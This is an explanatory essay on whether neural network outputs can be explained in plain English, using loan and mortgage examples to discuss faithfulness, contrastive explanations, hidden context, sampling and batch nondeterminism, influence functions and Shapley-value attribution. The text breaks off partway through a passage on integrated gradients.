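# Can a neural network's outputs be explained in plain English, and what is lost when such explanations are required?

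## What people ask for when they ask why a network gave an output

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a very large number of small calculations, using settings that no person chose individually. Hospitals use networks to grade mammograms, lenders can use them to score loan applications, and chat assistants run on them. When an output matters to someone, they usually want an explanation in words of why the network gave it. Researchers in "explainable AI", also called "interpretability", have built many methods that produce such explanations, but they disagree about how far to trust the results.

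### Numbers in, numbers out

A bank might run every loan application through a neural network. Each application enters as a row of numbers: income, debts as a share of income, late payments in the past two years, and age of the oldest account. The network has layers of nodes. Each node multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative results into zero. If a node receives a debt share of 0.5 with a weight of 2, and three late payments with a weight of 0.4, it computes 0.5 × 2 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2. It passes this result to the nodes of the next layer, which do the same with the numbers they receive. The last node produces a single number, which the bank treats as the chance of repayment. One applicant gets 0.41, and the bank refuses her loan because it approves nothing under 0.60.

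Activations are the lists of numbers that represent the state of each layer while the network processes her application, and they change with every applicant. The weights stay the same for everybody until the bank retrains the network. A training program, not an engineer, set the weights. It ran thousands of past loans through the network, compared each output with what had happened to the loan, and shifted every weight slightly in the direction that reduced the error, many times over. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result of such training as a dense web of connections that people cannot easily decipher.

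A chat model is also a network, but it has far more weights and takes text as input instead of application forms. Suppose the same woman asks one whether she should take a fixed or a variable rate, and it replies, "A fixed rate would suit you better." The context, which is everything the model receives when it produces a token, includes her question, hidden instructions from the company that runs the model, any documents the software has looked up, and the model's own earlier output. The software splits this text into tokens, which are often pieces of words, and represents them as numbers. The network uses these to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token (often with some randomness), adds it to the context and runs the network again for the next. A seven-word reply takes at least seven runs. The procedure does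 not require the model to arrive at a reason before it produces "fixed" rather than "variable".

### Three questions in one

The applicant who asks why the network refused her may want to know which facts about her application made the difference (the input question). A true answer might be that she had three late payments, and that with none she would have scored 0.66. An engineer at the bank is more likely to want to know which internal steps led from the application to the score (the mechanism question). The answer might be that one node in the second layer, which gives high values when late payments and heavy debts occur together, lowered the final sum. A regulator may want to know what in the network's training made it respond this way (the training question). Perhaps borrowers with recent late payments defaulted more often in the bank's records, and training adjusted the weights to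 match that pattern.

All of these explanations can be true of the same refusal, but they serve different purposes. Knowing about the late payments helps the applicant see what to put right before she applies again, but it doesn't help the engineer find out whether the network counts her debts twice. He can't work out the mechanism from the training records either, because two networks that start from different random weights can learn from the same records and end up with different internals. And a complete map of the nodes would not show the regulator that the records came from years when the bank lent to hardly anyone in some neighbourhoods.

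Research has split along the same lines. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe three communities that work largely apart. One scores the parts of the input for their influence on an output, another scores internal components, and a third scores training examples. They argue that all three use much the same techniques, in which researchers remove or disturb something and attribute the resulting change in the output to it. Researchers in the first community might delete an input, and those in the second might disturb a node. Those in the third might drop a past loan from the records and retrain the network, which takes a lot of computation if they must do it separately for each loan. Because these methods test the influence of different things, their answers aren't interchangeable, even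 though they share the same mathematics.

People can move from one of these questions to the next in an ordinary conversation without noticing. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller 2017), a review of what philosophers and psychologists know about how people explain things, includes an invented dialogue between a user and a program that labels pictures of arthropods. The user asks why an animal is a spider and not a beetle, and the program answers that it has eight legs, which is a fact about the input. When the user asks why eight, the program says that it counted the legs, which is an internal step, and marks them on the picture. The user then asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and it answers that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training set were labeled as spiders. Finally, the user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and the program replies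 that its function is only to classify arthropods. This last answer is about purpose and fits none of the three questions.

Miller also distinguishes explanation from justification. Justifying a decision means showing that it was a good one, and the bank could justify the loan refusal with facts that played no part in the network's calculation. Refused applicants often want both, but they rarely say which one they are asking for.

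### Refusal rather than approval

According to most of the work Miller reviews, why-questions are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. The philosopher Peter Lipton called what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. Speakers often leave the foil out. Miller gives the example of asking why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" explains why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either action equally well.

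Lipton's rule is that the answer must cite a causal difference, meaning some cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) quotes this rule in its case for contrastive explanations of algorithmic decisions. In the loan example, the right answer depends on which contrast the applicant has in mind. If she is asking why she was refused rather than approved, the three late payments are enough. If she is asking why she was refused when her neighbour got his loan, they may not be, since the neighbour might also have three late payments but no debts. If she is asking why she was refused this year when the same bank approved her last year, the true answer might be that the bank has replaced its network and nothing in her file has changed.

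Some philosophers don't accept that every why-question has a hidden foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, think people ask some questions without a foil, out of curiosity, and that these call for an unbroken causal chain. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, Ruben doubts that causal explanations must be contrastive and thinks older theories could handle them if they were. The dispute hardly matters for the loan, because a yes-or-no decision has an obvious foil. It matters more for the chat model, where "Why did it say fixed?" could mean fixed rather than variable, a flat recommendation rather than a list of pros and cons, or any answer rather than advice to see a broker. Picking the foil is far from trivial even for networks that only sort things into classes, as Jacovi and Goldberg, two researchers in language processing, observe in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their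 Social Attribution* (2020).

Naming a specific alternative allows a shorter answer. Miller notes that to explain why a picture was labelled "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to mention the six legs and leave out the wings and eyes. Answering "Why beetle rather than anything else?" would require all the causes. A short answer to a contrastive question can therefore leave out a great deal without being false, which is the best reason to think that a short, true explanation of a network might sometimes exist.

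### What would count as an answer

A plain-English explanation of why a network gave an output is short, uses ordinary words and is presented as true of the process that produced the output. It is easy to meet two of these requirements at once. For example, telling a loan applicant that "the bank is being careful this year" is short and uses ordinary words, but it may have nothing to do with the calculation. A printout of every weight and activation is true, but no applicant could use it. The dispute is over whether one statement can meet all three requirements, and some researchers argue that an accurate account has to be long.

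How short and how accurate an explanation should be depends on who is asking. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, compare a loan applicant with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. The applicant has little time, so she needs a short list, and every factor on it should be real because she will spend money or effort changing it. The scientist can accept a much longer list with some false leads, because she knows enough to rule them out and a missing factor would be worse for her. Subhash and colleagues measure brevity by the mental effort an explanation demands, and report that brevity often conflicts with accuracy.

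Researchers call that accuracy faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Either can occur without the other. Suppose the bank adds a second program, trained on letters loan officers once wrote, to draft a reason for each refusal. It produces "Your debts are high for your income", which is what a loan officer would have written. The sentence is plausible, but it isn't derived from the network, which may have refused the loan because of the late payments. Jacovi and Goldberg use a text generator of this kind as an example.

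An explanation can also be faithful to a model but implausible. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) cites earlier work on a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. The model rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients, presumably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. "Her risk is low because she has asthma" would be a faithful explanation of its output. Any doctor would find that absurd and would be right to stop using the model to decide whom to treat first, but an explainer that produced only convincing sentences would have hidden the fault.

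Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement at all, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. Nor do they think an explanation is shown to be faithful when it helps users make better decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random but meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and so make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent what influenced the output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly lists usefulness as a separate quality from faithfulness and plausibility.

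Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect anyone to find a perfectly faithful method, because an explanation approximates the network's process and so loses some of it. They propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task or kind of input. That standard seems sensible, but someone still has to decide how much is enough when a judge or a refused applicant relies on the explanation.

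### Transparent models and explanations supplied afterwards

One way to avoid the problem is to use a model that needs no separate explanation. Zachary Lipton calls a model transparent if people can grasp how it works, which could mean several things: that a person can work through the whole calculation by hand in a reasonable time, that each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning, or that mathematicians understand the training procedure well enough to prove where it will end up. He contrasts these with post hoc explanation, which is given afterward and can be informative without showing how the model works. The invented bank could have chosen a transparent model. FICO, whose credit scores American lenders use, has reported that it trains its credit models with logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, and gave interpretability as a reason.

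But Lipton cautions against assuming that simple formulas are transparent and networks are not. A formula with thousands of inputs is too big to hold in mind, and a compact network may be easier to follow than a deep decision tree. Even a single weight can be misleading. In a formula for flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the formula also includes old age and weak immunity.

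He also points out that humans aren't transparent in any of these senses. A loan officer who explains a refusal gives a post hoc account, and the process that produced her decision may differ from the one that produced her explanation. It would be odd to demand more of a network than of her, but the comparison isn't very reassuring. Lipton himself mentions institutions that attributed admissions decisions to "leadership" or "originality", explanations that often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

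Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that neural networks do have explanations. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four grades of breast density and agreed with expert assessments 90 per cent of the time in clinical use. They say an output can be explained by listing the network's weights, its connections and the numbers that encode the image, and adding the rule that the image gets the most probable grade. The grade follows from these by deduction, and deduction from laws and observations is a standard form of scientific explanation. They argue that networks also fit three other standard forms. On their view, a more complicated explanation may be a worse one, but it is still an explanation.

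An explanation can be too complex to understand, though this depends partly on the audience. An engineer may follow one that a radiologist cannot. Some philosophers object that an explanation nobody understands is not an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues reply that understanding something requires having an explanation of it, but that a person can have an explanation without understanding it. They point out that people learning a subject recite explanations they do not yet understand.

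Erasmus and colleagues seem right that the cause of the loan refusal can in principle be fully known, since the bank can inspect every number involved, but this doesn't help the applicant. She needs what they call interpretation, the step from one explanation to another that is easier to understand. For example, the bank could replace the network with a simpler function that gives similar outputs. One measure of similarity they offer is the squared difference between the two sets of outputs. A small difference shows that the simpler function usually agrees with the network about who gets a loan, but the two may still reach their decisions in different ways.

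## What counts as an input to the model

Everything the loan network received was on the refused applicant's form, so she can look there for the facts that made the difference. When she asked the chat model about mortgage rates, she typed one question, but the reply also depended on instructions she never saw, on a random number, and possibly on how many other people were using the service at that moment. Whether it is true to say "it said this because of that" depends on which of these count as inputs.

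### One test for every candidate

A chat reply is the value of a function with four arguments:

reply = F(w, c, u, h)

Here w is the weights, c is the context, u is the random numbers that the software uses to pick tokens, and h is the numerical conditions of the run, such as the type of chip and the number of requests the server is handling at once. If all four stay the same, so does the reply. Something counts as an input if changing it would change the output with everything else held fixed.

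Philosophers and lawyers call something that passes this test a but-for cause. Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick (2021), in *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens*, define it formally for a model f with a yes-or-no output, coded as 1 or 0. For a set S of inputs, they take the largest change in the output that anyone could produce by altering S and leaving the other inputs alone:

v(S) = max |f(x′) − f(x)|, over every x′ that matches x outside S

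v(S) is 1 if changing the inputs in S can flip the decision, and 0 otherwise. S is a but-for cause if v(S) is 1 and v is 0 for every smaller set inside S. In their example, an algorithm approves a loan if the applicant's credit score is over 700 and her balance is over $3,000. The algorithm refuses an applicant with a score of 750 and a balance of $2,500, and the only but-for cause is the balance. If her score were 650, raising either number alone would not change the decision, so the but-for cause would be the two together.

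The definition counts any change that flips the output. In practice, researchers usually compare the actual input with one alternative, called a baseline, and their results depend on which baseline they choose.

### The user's words and the rest of the context

Suppose the company that runs the assistant begins every conversation with an instruction to recommend fixed-rate loans. The woman mentions that her income is steady, asks which rate to take, and gets the reply "A fixed rate would suit you better." If she deletes the remark about her income, the reply stays the same, but if the company deletes its instruction, the model recommends a variable rate. The explanation "It recommended a fixed rate because your income is steady" is therefore false, even though her steady income was in the context and might be a good reason to choose a fixed rate. A document retrieved by the software, such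 as a news article predicting a sharp rise in interest rates, can have the same effect as the instruction.

Explaining the advice gets harder when the hidden instruction and the remark about her income would each have been enough to produce it. Deleting either one changes nothing, so neither is a but-for cause. Under the definition Biradar and colleagues use, the cause is the pair. An explanation that mentions only her income would still mislead her, since she would reasonably conclude that someone with an irregular income would get different advice.

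Hidden text can also affect outputs when nobody intends it to. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same model gives the same answers on different graphics processors (GPUs). One of their models, Llama-3.2, comes with a template that writes the current date into the system prompt, the hidden instructions at the start of the context. Experiments that ran past midnight therefore sent the model different tokens under settings that looked identical. This caused up to 37.60 per cent divergence between chips that would otherwise have agreed, even though the questions were maths and science problems whose right answers didn't depend on the date. Cooper and colleagues avoided blaming the hardware only because they found the date string and fixed it to a single value.

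A user is in a worse position than these researchers because she usually can't read the hidden part of the context. She can test the effect of her own words by changing them and asking again, but she can't test the effect of the company's hidden text.

### Letters and tokens

The words a user types reach the network as token numbers, not letters. Different companies split the same word differently. According to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), "antidisestablishmentarianism" becomes nine tokens for Claude and five for Gemini or Grok. A letter can affect the output only through the number of the token that contains it.

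The best-known consequence is that chat models miscount letters. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that, until recently, large language models could not count the r's in "strawberry". The usual explanation is that the model receives tokens rather than letters. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It tested how well eight openly available models counted the characters in English words. The models were right 97.7 per cent of the time for single-token words, but only 46.2 per cent of the time for words of six or more tokens. With reasoning mode switched on, the corresponding figures were 100 and 75 per cent.

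Words with more tokens are also longer, which could account for part of the decline. But Larni and colleagues also tested random strings of letters with the same lengths as the English words. Tokenizers break random strings into smaller pieces, with about 1.9 characters per token compared with 3.2 for English. If unfamiliarity were the main problem, the random strings should have been harder. Across all the tasks, the difference between English and random text was statistically significant in 25 of 197 comparisons, and the random text was easier in 23 of those 25.

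Saying that a model miscounted "because it can't see the letters" correctly describes what enters the network but, judging by *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026), poorly explains what goes wrong inside it. The researchers asked small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families how often a given letter occurs in a word, using questions whose answers were equally often one, two or three. The models did little better than guessing, yet a simple classifier trained on their activations could often read off the correct count. Because this didn't show that the network used the count, the researchers also copied activations from one run into another and measured the effect on the answer. They traced the errors to a few components in the last layers, which lowered the probability of the correct number. The information about letters had survived tokenization,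 but the network failed to turn it into an answer.

Newer models do better but are still unreliable. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the most advanced models of November 2025 answered the strawberry question correctly when asked directly, but could still fail when the word was misspelled or made up. This finding rests on a handful of screenshots from models that have since been replaced, so it is weak evidence about today's best systems. Among the open models that Larni and colleagues tested, larger ones counted characters much more accurately. Within one family, accuracy rose from 69.8 per cent for the smallest model to 95.8 per cent for the largest. Even the best model they tested could copy out the text between two given character positions in a long document only 6.75 per cent of the time.

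*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* also presents evidence that developers have trained recent models on the strawberry question itself. If so, the explanation "It answered three because it counted the r's" could be false even though the answer is right.

### Text the model has already written

Because each new token joins the context, the start of a reply is an input to the rest of it. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which x₀ stands for the whole prompt and x₁, x₂ and so on for the tokens of the reply:

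P(reply) = P(x₁ | x₀) × P(x₂ | x₀, x₁) × P(x₃ | x₀, x₁, x₂) × …

Suppose a model replies, "A fixed rate would suit you better. Lock it in for five years." The user asks why the model recommended five years. Part of the true answer is that the word "fixed" was already in the reply. Anyone who runs the model can check this by replacing "fixed" with "variable" and letting the model continue from that point. The advice would probably change, because there is little sense in locking in a variable rate.

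Suppose her remark about her steady income affected the second sentence only by making the word "fixed" more likely in the first. If we keep the first sentence in place and delete the remark, the second sentence does not change. If we delete the remark and let the model write the whole reply again, the second sentence may well change. So "It said five years because your income is steady" can be true of the reply as a whole even though it is false of the run that produced "five". Both tests hold everything else constant, but only the first counts the model's earlier text as part of "everything else".

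The order of the tokens also rules out some explanations. If a reply runs "fixed, because your income is steady", the network produced "fixed" before it produced the reason. The written reason therefore could not have influenced the choice, though the user's earlier remark about her income could have.

### The random draw

Suppose the model gives "fixed" a probability of 0.6 and "variable" a probability of 0.4, and the software picks "variable". The woman asks why she got "variable" rather than "fixed". Her prompt can't explain this, because the same prompt would have led to "fixed" in six runs out of ten. By Lipton's rule, the explanation has to cite a difference between what happened and the alternative, and the only difference here is the random number.

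Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, make this exact. In their definition, the function that produces the output takes two things, an input x and a sequence u of random whole numbers, each from 0 to n − 1. The software keeps drawing numbers until it has enough to finish the output. For a language model, this depends on how long the reply turns out to be, because every token uses up some of them. The probability of an output y given x is then the total probability of all the sequences that lead to it:

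Q(y | x) = sum of n^(−|u|) over every complete sequence u for which f(u, x) = y

where |u| is the length of the sequence. In the mortgage case, let the software draw a single digit from 0 to 9 and pick "fixed" for 0 to 5 and "variable" for 6 to 9. Each digit has a probability of 1/10, so Q("fixed" | x) = 6/10 and Q("variable" | x) = 4/10. If the software draws a 7, the reply is "variable". The prompt x settles the two probabilities, and it takes x and u together to settle the reply.

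Suzuki and Wang treat explaining an AI system as explaining Q, and they prove a limit on how short a completely faithful explanation of Q can be. When they apply the definition to a chat model, they describe x as the user's prompts arranged with tags. That would leave out hidden instructions, but the definition works just as well if x is the whole context.

The prompt cannot explain why she got "variable" rather than "fixed", but it can explain why the reply contained a type of mortgage rather than a recipe. If she had mentioned that she planned to sell the house within two years, the prompt may also explain why the probability of "variable" was 0.4 rather than 0.1. It is then reasonable to tell her, "You got this answer partly because you said you were selling soon", provided she understands this to mean that mentioning the sale made the answer more likely.

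The random numbers are not truly random, either. Suzuki and Wang point out that real software uses a pseudo-random generator, a program that produces random-looking numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value called a seed. An engineer who has recorded the seed can replay the draw and get "variable" every time. For the engineer, "because the seed was 4817" is a true and complete answer to the woman's question, but it doesn't help her because the seed has nothing to do with mortgages.

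### Other people's requests

Companies can remove the random draw by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token. Even then, the same prompt can produce different replies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test on a large open model, Qwen3-235B. The researchers sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included the date of Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

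The differences start with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU and got exactly the same result each time. This showed that the order does not vary for the reason many engineers had assumed, which was that a GPU works on many sums in parallel and adds whichever finishes first.

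A server groups requests from different users into a batch and processes them together, and the number of requests in a batch varies. With a large batch, each core of the chip can work through whole sums by itself, but with a small one some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine the parts afterwards. That changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. Usually this has no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks first, and the model then generates every later token from a different text. When the researchers replaced the relevant routines with ones that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. The replacement routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some optimization.

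Thinking Machines Lab notes that the server is deterministic if its input is the full set of requests, but that from one user's point of view, other users' requests are a source of randomness rather than an input. The but-for test gives a more definite answer. The number of requests is an input to the server's computation, because changing it can change the reply even when the prompt and weights stay the same. The content of the other users' requests is not an input on this account, because no information passes from them into that user's request.

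Yuan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that a model's output can depend on the number and type of GPUs as well as batch size, and that tiny rounding differences early on can lead a reasoning model to a different chain of thought. Cooper and colleagues report that in that study a model's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems varied by up to 9 per cent across twelve configurations. They also developed routines that fix the order of addition on every chip. With these routines, the core calculations were bit-for-bit identical on three generations of GPU, though the routines don't cover every step of the network.

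These cases mostly concern near-ties, where either token would have been a reasonable choice. Software faults can have larger effects. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that affected its Claude models in August and September 2025. One was a server misconfiguration that sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that didn't belong in the reply, so a question asked in English might have received an answer with a Thai greeting in the middle. The user's prompt would not have explained why the Thai was there. Another bug sometimes discarded the most probable token, but only at certain batch sizes, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

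### Weights and training data

The weights pass the but-for test, since a model with different weights would give different replies. But they were the same for every reply the model gave that day, so they can't explain why it answered one woman differently from another, or why its answer changed when one of them reworded her question.

The training data affect a reply only through the weights, because the network does not use the data when it runs. If we hold the weights fixed, deleting a training document changes nothing. To count the data as an input, we have to treat the training process as part of the system and write the weights as the result of training on a set of texts D. We can then ask what the model would have said if the developer had left out a particular text and trained again. To answer this directly for every text, the developer would need to retrain the model once per text,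 which nobody can afford for a large model.

Influence functions are a way of estimating the answer without retraining. For a training text z and an output q, the score is:

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which is high when the model gives a text a low probability. ∇L(z) lists how the loss on z would change if each weight rose slightly, and ∇L(q) does the same for q. When the lists agree, adjusting the weights to fit z also makes q more probable. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the loss on the whole training set rises as the weights move. Its inverse gives more importance to movements that barely raise that loss.

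With two weights, the lists might be (2, 1) for z and (3, −1) for q. Without H, the score would be 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5, which suggests that z made q more likely. But suppose the rest of the data resist changes to the first weight with a strength of 1 and to the second with a strength of 0.1. Dividing each product by its resistance gives 6 − 10 = −4, which suggests that z made q less likely. Real models have too many weights to compute H exactly, so all practical methods approximate it.

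The theory also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens in large networks. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore interprets influence as the model's response to giving a sentence slightly more weight in training, not as a direct prediction of how the model would behave without that sentence.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested how well such scores find the right texts. They took a grammatical pattern, such as the one that allows "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars", and trained one small language model on a full set of texts and another on the same set without the sentences that contained the pattern. They did the same with facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They kept only the cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong, because the removed sentences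 must have mattered there. For these cases, they checked how many of the ten sentences scored as most influential came from the removed group.

Up to 86 per cent did for the "there are" pattern, but the best figure for facts was 35 per cent. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things it connected, for example Paris but not France, and 19 per cent mentioned both. A sentence that mentions only one may still have contributed to the answer, since a model can get an answer right partly by favouring names that appeared often in its training data. But someone who asked where the model learned that Paris is the capital of France would not expect to be shown a sentence that doesn't mention France. The models were also much smaller than current chat models, so the results may not carry over.

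Many facts may have no single source. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences supporting the facts that their Wikipedia model had learned, its accuracy on Wikipedia-supported facts fell by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5 per cent. It lost some facts and gained others. The explanation "It said this because it was trained on that article" could easily fail the but-for test even if the article states the fact explicitly.

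OLMoTrace, a simpler tool described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), searches the training data for passages that match parts of the output word for word. It can show where a sentence occurs in the data, which is useful for spotting copied text. But a match does not show that the model would have written anything different without that passage.

### The same sentence, true and false

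Whether an explanation of the form "it said this because of that" is true depends on what counts as an input and what counts as part of the process. Biradar and colleagues assume for simplicity that no input causes another, and they admit that this loses some generality. The assumption fails in a chat product, because the user's words can determine which documents the software looks up and gives to the network as further inputs.

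Suppose the woman mentions that she is a first-time buyer. The software searches for those words, finds a leaflet that recommends fixed rates, and adds it to the context. With the leaflet, the probability of "fixed" is 0.6. Without the remark, the software would have found a different leaflet and the probability would have been 0.2. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "fixed" if the number is below the probability. It draws 0.15, so she gets "fixed". Someone tells her, "It recommended a fixed rate because you said you were a first-time buyer."

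| Where the boundary lies | What happens if we delete her remark | Is the sentence true? |
|---|---|---|
| Around the network, with the leaflet as an input that stays in place | The probability of "fixed" stays at 0.6 | No |
| Around the whole product, with the random draw left open | The probability falls from 0.6 to 0.2 | Yes, as a statement about the odds |
| Around the whole product, with the draw held at 0.15 | The reply is still "fixed", because 0.15 is below 0.2 | No |

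If the draw had been 0.45, the reply would have changed to "variable", so the last answer would have been yes. An engineer who replays the run from a saved copy of the context will conclude that the remark made no difference, while a colleague who tests the whole product many times will find that it tripled the chance of "fixed", and both will have done the test correctly. An accurate explanation would be, "Because you said you were a first-time buyer, our software added a leaflet, and with that leaflet the model recommends a fixed rate about three times in five, instead of one in five." This is still fairly short and plain, but the company could write it only if it had recorded what the software looked up and had run the comparison.

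## Explaining an output by the parts of the input that mattered

Explanations of decisions usually name one or two facts from the person's file, as in "We refused your loan because your income is low." To check such an explanation, someone has to work out how much each input contributed to the result. There is more than one correct way to do that, even when the model's only inputs are the numbers on an application form.

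Feature attribution methods score each part of the input by its contribution to the output, and a simple template can turn the highest scores into a sentence. In KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton imagines such a sentence for a diabetes model: the model predicts diabetes because of high sugar intake and a large body mass index, though frequent exercise slightly lowered the probability.

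### Sharing out the credit

The best-known scores are Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game fairly among players who had cooperated. In feature attribution, the players are the features (the individual inputs), and the winnings are the difference between this person's output and the average output. We start with none of her features filled in and add them one at a time, noting how much the output changes at each step. The change depends on what we have already added, so we repeat this for every possible order and take the average:

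φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of features that come before feature i in a given order, and v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have her values and the rest take values from some other source. The difficulty is choosing that source.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example that can be recast as a loan decision. Let x₁ be 1 if the applicant has a low income and 0 if not, and let x₂ be 1 if she rents her home and 0 if she owns it. The model computes f = x₁, where 1 means refusal, and ignores x₂. In the bank's records, half the applicants have low incomes. All of those rent and all the others own their homes, so x₁ and x₂ are always equal. The bank refuses an applicant whose values are (1, 1). Her output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves a difference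 of 0.5 to divide between the two features.

One way to fill in a missing value is to use the values that occur with the known one in the records. If we know only that a person rents, we fill in a low income, because renters in the records have low incomes. The other way is to choose the income independently of whether the person rents, so that a renter's income is low half the time.

| Values we keep | v, filled from what occurs together | v, set independently |
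|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Low income only | 1 | 1 |
| Renting only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the first column of results, whichever feature comes first raises the output from 0.5 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each feature comes first in one of the two orders, so each scores (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25. In the last column, income adds 0.5 in both orders and renting adds nothing, so income scores 0.5 and renting scores 0.

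A template would turn the first pair of scores into "We refused you because your income is low and you rent" and the second into "We refused you because your income is low." Neither calculation contains a mistake, but the first sentence gives renting as a reason even though the model never uses it.

### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues think the second calculation is the right one. They distinguish a person's true features from the values someone feeds into the algorithm. The two normally match, but an engineer can type "owner" into the housing field and leave the low income in place, even if no one in the records has that combination. The effect of that change on the output is a fact about the model and doesn't depend on how income and housing influence each other in the world.

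On this reading, "because your income is low" is a statement about the number in the income field. It doesn't mean that earning more would get her the loan. She might have to change jobs to earn more, which would also change the entry for years with her current employer, and that could affect the model's output.

The objection to setting features independently is that it runs the model on combinations that never occur. If the training data contained no low-income homeowners, the network never learned to respond sensibly to them, so its outputs for them could be arbitrary, and the scores would partly reflect those outputs.

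Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each kind of Shapley value suits a different purpose. They trained a model on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by both kinds. They then replaced the features with average values one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed interventional values, which set features independently, than when they followed observational values, which respect correlations. Interventional values had a built-in advantage, because they measure the effect of changing one field and leaving the others alone, which is exactly what the test does. The test is still relevant to a refused applicant who asks what the model responded to, because that question is about the same effect.

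The observational values did better in their second case. They took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes. They then trained a model that tends to use one gene from each correlated group and leave out the rest. Observational values spread credit over the whole group, and so identified more of the 40 genes. A biologist would want that, since she cares about the disease and might have used any of several models.

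Observational values can also reveal proxies. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths from health survey data with a model that did not use body mass index. Body mass index still received credit because it correlates with waist circumference and other features the model did use. If a bank deletes ethnicity from its forms but keeps postcodes, a score for ethnicity could alert a regulator to a real problem. "We refused you because of your ethnicity" would still be a false description of the calculation. Chen and colleagues note that simpler tests of correlation can also find proxies.

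*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option: filling in missing features according to what causes what. In the small example, if low income causes people to rent, then we learn nothing about someone's income by making her a renter, and renting scores 0. If renting caused low income instead, the scores would be 0.25 each. Calculating these scores requires knowing the causal structure first, and banks rarely know it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two main versions as controversial.

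### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline also changes the scores. The effect is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Janzing and colleagues give the formula for a feature's score there:

score = weight × (her value − average value)

Suppose a bank's formula adds 0.01 for every $1,000 of income, and an applicant earns $30,000. If the average applicant earns $45,000, her income scores 0.01 × (30 − 45) = −0.15, and the bank can tell her that it counted against her. If the bank compares her only with first-time buyers, who earn $25,000 on average, her income scores +0.05 and counts in her favour. The formula and her application are the same in both cases. "Your income is low" is a comparison, but it leaves out the group the bank compared her with.

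Some popular methods use a single baseline input instead of an average. Integrated gradients, for example, moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x and adds up the slope of the output along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line from x′ to x

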